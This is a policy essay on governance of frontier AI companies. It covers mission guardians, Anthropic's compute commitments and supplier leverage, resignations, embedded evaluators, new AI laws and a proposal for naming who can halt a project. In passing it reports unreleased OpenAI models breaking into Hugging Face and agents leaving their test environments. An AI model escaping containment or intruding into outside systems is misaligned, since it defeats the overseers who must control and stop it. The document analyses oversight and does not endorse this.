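Fried and Reiter call the arrangement a spectacular failure because the directors harmed investors and also defeated their own purpose. Their case that the directors defeated their own purpose is convincing as far as Israel is concerned, but the harm to investors is less certain. They note that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value soon after the announcement, but the company also published disappointing results around then, and a headline they cite attributes the fall to rising commodity prices. New York's pension fund sold $111 million of Unilever stock, less than 0.1% of the company's value. Fried has also been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. Still, Unilever clearly suffered years of lawsuits and bad publicity over a small part of its business.

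One disastrous decision is also a narrow basis for judging 25 years. If the board's account of the Waterbury factory is right, the directors kept it open when an ordinary subsidiary would have closed it. They also kept the company giving to charity, and the foundation was still receiving about $5 million a year by 2025. Fried and Reiter themselves argue that the Israel decision fell outside the mission in the 2000 agreement, which focused on matters such as sustainability, philanthropy and opposition to growth hormones in milk. If they are right, defining the guardians' job more precisely, or having a quick way to settle disputes about it, might have prevented the worst of the conflict.

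The directors' power was also limited. They could object to a license, but Unilever controlled the staff and operations and transferred the Israeli business without them. Their right to choose their own successors looked secure for 25 years, until a new parent company changed the bylaws. The former directors say the change was illegal, but they lost their seats long before a court could decide.

### Hershey, Novo Nordisk and foundations that want profit

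Foundations or trusts control many successful companies without such conflicts. The Hershey Trust holds roughly 80% of the votes at the American chocolate maker Hershey and uses its income from the company to support a school. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints a majority of the directors of the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. The foundation aims to give the company a stable basis for its business and research, and to support medical research, diabetes hospitals, and scientific, humanitarian and social causes.

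Fried and Reiter explain that both bodies need the company to make money, so they want much the same things as other investors. The Hershey trustees would breach their duty if they appointed directors who put another goal ahead of profit. Even if they came to believe that sugar harms the public, they could not appoint a board that would sell less chocolate for that reason.

Eldar and Ørberg, whom Fried and Reiter cite, distinguish companies that a nonprofit controls for income from those it controls for a social purpose. Research on foundation-owned companies mostly concerns the first type. Eldar and Ørberg conclude that Novo Nordisk maximizes the value of its cash flows much as its for-profit competitors do. Klick and Sitkoff found that the Hershey Trust's control has some costs, because trustees can have different preferences from other investors. Novo Nordisk's foundation also protects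 the company from takeovers and activist investors. That protection could help a patient company invest in safety, but these findings do not show that it does.

Some companies controlled by a foundation or trust do have a social purpose, including Patagonia, which makes outdoor clothing, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. But neither has outside investors whom the controlling body could harm. OpenAI's Foundation has features of both types, since its mission is to benefit humanity but it owns a large stake in the company. Novo Nordisk's success is therefore weak evidence either that such a foundation would give up profit for safety or that doing so would be painless.

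### How far the findings carry over to AI

AI companies have something in common with both nursing homes and nuclear plants:

| | Nursing homes | Nuclear plants | Frontier AI companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can customers judge safety? | Poorly | They rarely need to, because the electricity is the same | They notice everyday faults but not rare dangers |
| Does a failure cost the owner revenue? | Often very little | Yes, because a shutdown stops sales | Yes, if customers leave or sue; less if strangers bear the harm |
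| How closely do regulators watch? | They set care standards, but compliance fell after private equity purchases | They inspect plants and can shut them down | Few inspect models or tests |
| How common is the harm? | Deaths are common enough to compare | Minor events are infrequent and disasters extremely rare | Minor incidents occur; the worst harms have no precedent |

Faults that annoy an AI company's customers are like reactor breakdowns, because the company loses business. Harm to strangers is closer to the nursing home case, and in one respect worse, because the victims never chose the product. Stronger profit pressure would therefore probably make AI companies more careful about reliability and less careful about large harms to outsiders. We can't infer the size of that effect in AI from the 11% increase in deaths.

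The Hugging Face break-in shows how weak the nuclear industry's financial incentive for safety can be at an AI company. OpenAI lost research time but no sales when it stopped testing the unreleased models behind the break-in. If the company automatically had to suspend product sales after such an incident, even an owner who cared only about money would have wanted better monitoring.

The findings about debt and closure may also apply to AI companies. Quality fell most at nursing homes with large liabilities, and Hausman worries about nuclear plants with no future profits to protect. An AI company that owes tens of billions of dollars for computing, or that expects to stop competing, could be tempted to skip precautions for similar reasons. This is only an analogy, but it is a reason to watch a company's finances as well as its board.

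Nobody can yet measure the worst AI risks the way researchers measured nursing home deaths. Suppose one company runs a 1% risk of disaster each year, and another, under better control, runs half that risk. There is an 86% chance that neither has a disaster in ten years, in which case their safety records would look identical. Nuclear researchers face the same problem, so they count smaller events instead. AI researchers might count how often an agent leaves its test environment, but the counts would be comparable only if companies monitored their tests equally closely.

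The Ben & Jerry's case is most relevant to AI companies as a warning that unexpected conflicts can arise years after a board is set up. Nobody who set up its board in 2000 would have expected a fight over Israel two decades later, and Fried and Reiter expect the risk of a similar surprise at OpenAI to grow as its directors change. The consequences of a mistake are very different, however, because Unilever could restore ice cream sales, but nobody can recall a model's weights after a thief copies them or undo a catastrophe.

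That difference justifies tolerating more unnecessary caution from an AI company's guardians. In the invented company from earlier, a month's delay cost $2 billion and prevented $10 billion of expected harm when the danger was real. If a guardian delayed five models for a month each, four of them needlessly, the delays would cost the company $10 billion and prevent $10 billion of expected harm. If rivals replaced half of what the company withheld, each useful delay would prevent only $5 billion of expected harm, and the guardian could make at most three needless delays for every two useful ones before the cost exceeded the harm prevented.

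## Do staff, suppliers, evaluators and laws constrain a company more than its board does?

A board can order a delay only if the company can survive it. Suppliers expect payment even when a model is delayed for more tests, staff can quit, and regulators can penalize a company whatever its directors think. Not all of these groups can stop a project, and some can only publicize it.

| Force | What it can stop | What it can only reveal | Does it need the board's consent? |
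| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suppliers and lenders | Computing capacity or financing, where a contract allows it | Very little, since most terms are confidential | To sign the contract, but not to enforce it |
| Staff | Almost any project, if enough of them leave together | Dangers that outsiders cannot see | No |
| Evaluators working inside the company | Nothing | What they find, after any redactions | Yes, the company has to let them in |
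| Laws and courts | Whatever a regulator or judge has the power to forbid | Safety frameworks and serious incidents | No |

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's IPO required it to publish more about its suppliers than its rivals have. The published totals for its computing commitments differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, mainly because they include different things.

The lowest total for Anthropic's compute commitments, $417 billion, comes from the October prospectus. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) describes it as future leases of computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) adds capacity that Anthropic will receive between 2028 and 2031. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) starts from cloud contracts and then adds leased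 chips. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) and *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) describe two later totals from amended filings.

| Total | What it counts | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $417 billion | Contracts that start in 2026 or 2027 and last from one to 20 years | Forlini |
| $475 billion | Cloud computing purchases | Kahn |
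| $542–567 billion | The $417 billion, plus an estimated $125–150 billion for later capacity | Forlini |
| Up to $750 billion | The $475 billion, plus leased chips | Kahn |
| About $800 billion | All computing commitments in the October prospectus | Mowshowitz |
| $895.4 billion | All purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, in the November 2 filing | Rijo |
| $900.9 billion | The same, in the November 10 filing | EconoTimes |

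Even the largest figure may be incomplete. Zinner (2026) notes in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that the October filing's table of contractual commitments excluded the $125–150 billion estimate. If the November filings also excluded it, the full amount is more than $1 trillion.

But about half of the $900.9 billion falls after 2030, and some of it is less certain than the rest. The firmest part is the $276.2 billion in minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic owes this whether or not it uses the capacity, though Sean (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that it pays only as the suppliers deliver it. Zinner explains that Anthropic can leave each of those three agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches it. By contrast, it could avoid much of the $120.5 billion it may spend with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business,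 because either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after early 2027.

### What a 90-day delay would cost

The filings allow a rough answer to Sharma's question about a 90-day delay. Anthropic had $131 billion before the IPO and kept about $117 billion of the proceeds, so it has around $248 billion, minus what it has spent since.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was almost $17 billion. If the delayed model would have raised sales by 10%, waiting would cost $1.7 billion, or 0.7% of the company's cash. If customers also took 25% of their existing business elsewhere, the cost would rise to about $6 billion. Even if Anthropic sold nothing for three months, waiting would cost only about 7% of its cash.

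The computing bills would continue, but Anthropic could use the computers to serve existing models, run the extra tests or do research. It already had an operating loss of $567 million in that quarter, though Rijo reports that this included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

Losing customers is the bigger worry. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and Kahn reports that many of its contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. A 90-day delay could therefore cost Anthropic far more than 90 days of extra sales if a rival released a better model in the meantime.

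A long pause would be much harder to afford. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level until the end of 2030, the company would take in about $288 billion and owe about $452 billion for computing. The $164 billion gap would use up two-thirds of its cash before it paid any staff, and roughly $449 billion in commitments would still be due after 2030. Anthropic could cancel some contracts, but that would not solve the basic problem. According to EconoTimes, Dario Amodei has said that the company plans for growth near the 10th percentile of what it expects, which is presumably still above zero.

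So Anthropic's board can afford to delay a model for a few months, but not to stop the company's growth for several years. The company's leaders accepted that limit when they signed the contracts. A guardian who wants to keep the option of a long pause would have to object before such contracts are signed, perhaps years before anyone knows which model will be dangerous.

### How suppliers can apply pressure

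Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic, own shares in it, buy its models and compete with it. Forlini quotes the prospectus as warning that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". They hold no general votes, but some of the financing on offer to Anthropic depends on how fast it grows:

- **Google** can defer financing if Anthropic misses revenue targets. About $10 billion of that financing remained after the IPO.
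- **Amazon** offers up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity.
- **Broadcom**, a chipmaker, will lend up to $42 billion to cover rent on its equipment. Rijo found that the notes carry 9% interest normally and 13% if Anthropic issues them during a period of breach.

If a safety delay made Anthropic miss a revenue target, Google could withhold $10 billion while sales were weak. That would hurt Anthropic but not ruin it, since $10 billion is about 4% of its cash. A default on the Broadcom lease would be worse. KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* reports that a default could make much of the rent due at once and restrict Anthropic's use of Broadcom's loan to pay it. With $248 billion in cash, Anthropic would not default because of one late model, but a company with less cash might.

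Musk's SpaceXAI has the simplest way to hurt Anthropic, because it could stop supplying computing power with 90 days' notice. Anthropic's trustees have no power to cut off the company's computing. Once all the capacity it supplies is running, SpaceXAI will receive about $3.1 billion a month from Anthropic.

Suppliers do not always want an AI company to move quickly. Google and SpaceXAI would gain customers if Anthropic slowed down, while Broadcom wants Anthropic to keep renting equipment. There is no evidence that a supplier has used its contracts to influence a safety decision.

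### What changed after people resigned

OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 that employees can overturn a board's decision when hundreds of them threaten to leave. Far fewer people resigned over safety in 2026, and it is hard to find a decision that their resignations clearly changed.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September had the most visible aftermath. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) described a surge in public attention to AI risk. Within days, Amodei called for a slower pace, but he gave other reasons for it, so the resignation may have affected only the timing of his call or had no effect on it.

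By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". According to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026), OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. It let in more evaluators in November, but Altman had promised to do so before Robinson's departure became public.

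On October 8 Yoshua Bengio went further, urging safety-minded employees to leave the leading companies in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). No company has publicly changed a policy in response. Whether his advice would reduce risk probably depends on each employee's job. Coxon worked on pretraining, so his company lost someone who was making models more capable, whereas Robinson's lost someone who told the public about their dangers. If everyone who worried about safety left, a company would lose some of its skill and reputation, but also the people most likely to notice a problem and object.

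Outsiders tried to pressure Anthropic just before its IPO. On November 18 the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling it "not a safe AI company", partly because the company warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it. The organizers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and some people who want AI to advance faster, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

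Investors seem to have ignored the statement. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the day before it, estimated a price of $70 to $78 a share. The shares sold for $83 and rose sharply the next morning. Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic announced its training delay, which addressed part of the complaint, but the company did not restore the promise to pause. Amodei had already argued for a slower pace in his September essay, so the statement was probably not the main cause of the delay.

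These cases suggest that individual employees influence a company mostly by revealing dangers. This can make a danger harder to ignore, but managers decide what to do about it unless many employees act together. Employees might also act together against caution, as OpenAI's staff arguably did when they forced Altman's return.

### What evaluators may see and publish

The evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI admitted in autumn 2026 know more than most outsiders and have less to lose than employees. Anthropic announced on October 15 that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, would get access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

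In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo tests models for deception, and Transluce and Goodfire study how models work internally. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

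An evaluation's scope matters as much as the right to publish its results, because an evaluator who is completely free to publish can still miss the most important evidence. The researchers who examined the Hugging Face break-in, for example, could not check what OpenAI's staff had noticed in May.

Rosenbacke and colleagues think that comparing outside evaluators to bank examiners makes AI companies look better supervised than they are. A bank supervisor does not depend on the bank for pay, can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and can freeze a product or block a dividend. The researchers found no frontier AI company that had said who outside the company could stop anything it did. If METR's staff discovered that an Anthropic model was dangerous, they could tell the company and publish a report, but Anthropic could still release the model.

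Publishing evaluators' findings might be enough in many cases, because a company would be embarrassed to release a model that evaluators it had invited had called dangerous. Publication might also help a board, which otherwise depends on managers for information. OpenAI's directors in 2023 could have used a report from people who did not work for Altman. But even a power to stop a release only helps if someone uses it. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had worried about the bank for years, yet it never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

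### What the laws require

New laws do not need a board's consent, and they apply to Meta and xAI as well as to companies with a mission guardian. The main ones deal with internal governance in different ways:

| Law | When it applies | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Developers must publish and follow a safety framework, including internal governance practices; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; and protect whistleblowers |
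| New York's RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Rules similar to California's, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers from 2028 |
| The EU's AI Act | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Makers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents |

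Most of the dates and duties in the American laws appear in The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Companies that sign the European law's voluntary code of practice agree to assign responsibility for serious risks at every level, including board oversight.

The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million in less than eight minutes. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% would be about $2 billion. The European Commission can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, so the EU's law is the only one of the four with a clear power to stop a model.

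A law can influence a board even if its fines are small. Delaware courts do not let directors knowingly break the law, even when the profit would exceed the penalty, so even a board that cares only about shareholders has to take a legal duty seriously.

### Does law replace good governance or depend on it?

Law can replace good governance where the rule is clear and outsiders can check compliance. If a law requires companies to publish a framework, for example, anyone can see whether Meta has done so, however many votes Zuckerberg holds. A rule that applies to every company also weakens the replacement argument, because a careful company does not lose customers to a careless one by following it.

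Courts could constrain companies further. EconoTimes reports that a group of California nonprofits has sued five groups of AI developers and asked a judge to bar them from developing or deploying more capable systems. If the judge agreed, the order would bind the developers whatever their directors thought of those systems.

But most of the new laws depend on the companies' own judgment and monitoring. Each company writes its own framework and decides how much risk to accept, and it can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. OpenAI's staff did not understand the warning signs of May 2026 until July, so a 72-hour reporting deadline would have done little good in May. A company may also have less to report if it monitors its models badly.

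California's law requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers, and to share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. The reports would give useful information to a board that wants to act, but a board can also read them and do nothing, unless the company is breaking a rule.

Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that governments should regulate the company rather than the individual model. Models change almost weekly, and a threshold that covers only the most advanced ones today will soon cover many ordinary ones. Rules for a company can also cover its research practices and the models it uses only internally, such as those that broke into Hugging Face.

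Ball proposes that governments license private bodies to certify developers that meet a high standard of care. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. That protection would give developers less reason to be careful, but the effect is small in the invented company from earlier. Its board would delay a risky model if it valued outsiders' losses at about 16 cents on the dollar or more. If legal protection cut the company's share of the harm from 5% to 2.5%, that threshold would rise to about 18 cents. The trade could therefore be worthwhile if certification improved safety even slightly. It would be a bad trade if companies could choose the most lenient certifier, which Ball's proposal includes safeguards against.

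Law seems better at setting minimum standards than at deciding whether a particular new model is safe enough. Legislators can't anticipate every strange test result, so someone in the company still has to judge the ones they didn't foresee. A regulator with its own technical staff and the power to stop a release would change this, but the American state laws have not created one.

### Who can say no?

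Rosenbacke and colleagues want every company to publicly answer three questions. Who inside can stop a project, and who is accountable for letting it continue? Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds new AI faster than anyone can check it?

They accept an answer only if it has four things:

- **A named person**, not a committee or a job title, who made the decision and can explain it.
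- **A date** when the arrangement took effect or will take effect.
- **A number** that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge.
- **A stop** that someone has used or tested under independent observation, or an honest admission that nobody has.

OpenAI could pass part of this test. It can name Altman and Zico Kolter as people with the power to stop it, date its agreement with California to October 2025, and point to two formal requests for a delay, but it can't say publicly how long the delays lasted. Anthropic can name its chief executive and responsible scaling officer, and can cite its delay of training in November as a stop it used, but there is no public example of the trust using its veto. Neither company can name an outsider with the power to stop it.

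The third question may soon become urgent. Rijo found that Anthropic warns in its amended filing that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. Suppose a company builds a model every six months and takes four months to check each one. If AI cuts the building time to three months, the company will build four models in a year but finish checking only three. Rosenbacke and colleagues call unfinished checks "review debt", and want companies to publish how long building and checking take and decide in advance what they must finish before the next step.

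A single company could start publishing the answers on its own, because doing so would cost little and would not require anyone to slow down. Giving an outsider the power to stop a company would need a contract. The contract could be written to take effect only once enough rivals had signed, which would reduce the fear of falling behind. However, a company facing an expensive stop might withdraw, so the paper concludes that lasting control needs a law.

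Three of the proposal's four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they might benefit if companies adopted it. Naming one person could encourage that person to choose whatever is easiest to defend, as surgeons may refuse very sick patients to keep their death rates low. And a named person cannot stop a system that nobody has learned to monitor or shut down.

The demand for a tested stop is still useful because a company could run the test without waiting for a dangerous model. OpenAI could let Kolter order a halt to a harmless training run without warning the staff involved, and METR's evaluators could time how long the halt took. Anthropic could run the same test with one of its trustees if it first gave the trustees the power to order a halt.
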